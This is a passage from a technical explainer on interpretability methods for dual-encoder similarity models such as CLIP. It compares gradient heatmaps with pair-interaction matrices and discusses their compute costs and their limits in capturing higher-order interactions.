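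In the gradient version, a single column takes roughly as much compute as an ordinary heatmap. One forward pass that carries derivatives through the partner's encoder gives xʹⱼ ∂φ/∂xʹⱼ, the chosen feature's part of the embedding, and one backward pass through the other encoder then gives the map.

Looking at one word at a time can also separate effects that a heatmap mixes together. Moeller and colleagues selected COCO photographs whose captions mention at least two different objects in the image. The score between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. An ordinary heatmap adds these scores together, so an object that strongly matches its own word can look weak because its score with another word is negative.

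### What the extra detail costs

A complete pair matrix takes much more computation than a gradient heatmap, which needs one backward pass. For embeddings with h coordinates, Hessian × Product and BiLRP need 2h passes, or 1,024 at 512 coordinates. Integrated Jacobians repeat these passes at each step along the path, so the 50 steps that Moeller and colleagues use bring the total to 51,200. They keep this manageable by propagating back only to the second-to-last layer of each encoder.

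Another way to save time is to shorten the embedding. Projecting VGG-16's outputs onto 100 dimensions, as described earlier, reduces the calculation to 200 passes. The matrix then explains the projected score, which differs from the original. With a standard Gaussian projection and the original embedding lengths held fixed, a cosine of 0.5 would typically shift by about 0.11. Eberle and colleagues found the explanations detailed enough, but small entries in such a matrix are less trustworthy than large ones.

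In the earlier example with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens, FIxLIP, the masking method from Baniecki and colleagues, has to estimate 25,425 interactions. The main experiments use about two million similarity scores per explanation. Because the two encoders work separately, pairing about 1,450 masked images with as many masked captions would give that many scores. Pairing them this way made the model's share of the computation more than 20 times faster, and the whole procedure about five times faster. Baniecki and colleagues estimate that first-order methods take about one second, based on the timings in *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), but warn that this may cover only the map of the image.

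For larger inputs, FIxLIP first ranks patches and tokens by their first-order scores, then estimates interactions only among the highest, for example the top 72, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This is a sensible use of a heatmap, but it can remove a patch whose strong match and strong conflict cancel out, which is the kind of patch a pair matrix should reveal. Keeping all 5,880 patch-token pairs avoids this but leaves out the interactions within each input.

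### What a pair matrix leaves out

Of the 25,425 interactions, 19,545 are between two patches or two words. Hessian × Product, BiLRP and integrated Jacobians have no entries for these, and even FIxLIP covers only pairs. These limits matter when a match depends on a combination of words.

Suppose a caption matches a photograph of a sausage in a bun only if it contains both "hot" and "dog". Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the respective words are present, and let y be 1 when the sausage is in the photograph, so that the score is x₁x₂y. With a baseline of zero, integrated Jacobians assign 0.5 to the pair of "hot" and the sausage and 0.5 to the pair of "dog" and the sausage. The score 0.5x₁y + 0.5x₂y has the same pair matrix, but deleting "hot" lowers the first score to 0 and the second only to 0.5. The pair matrix therefore doesn't capture the interaction among three features, just as a heatmap doesn't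 capture the interaction between two.

The rows and columns may also not correspond exactly to places in the input. By the second-to-last layer of CLIP, attention has mixed information between positions, so a patch of tennis court may carry information about the racket next to it. Opitz and colleagues likewise warn that, in text, matching the final vectors of two tokens is not the same as matching the words at those positions.

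This makes a finding by Moeller and colleagues harder to interpret. They looked at about 200 image–caption pairs per model in which less than 20% of the score for a word fell inside the box around the object it names. About half showed scenes such as bathrooms or baseball fields, whose contents usually appear together. They suggest that CLIP has trouble telling such objects apart, but a model that can tell them apart could also produce this pattern if the surrounding patches contain information about the object. Tracing the scores back to the pixels and words would help to decide between these explanations, but they say this takes a great deal of computation.

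A complete matrix is also too large to read. Two 8,000-token documents have 64 million token pairs, and Opitz and colleagues expect that explanations this detailed may need explaining too. Moeller and colleagues let the reader select a phrase or a box and add up its scores, which produces a heatmap for that selection. This works well for readers who already suspect a particular match. Sorting the pairs by size can reveal a match that nobody suspected, such as the earlier one between "doll" and "dollar". But sorting could easily miss a shortcut like the table borders in VGG-16, where many small entries might together make up a large part of the score.
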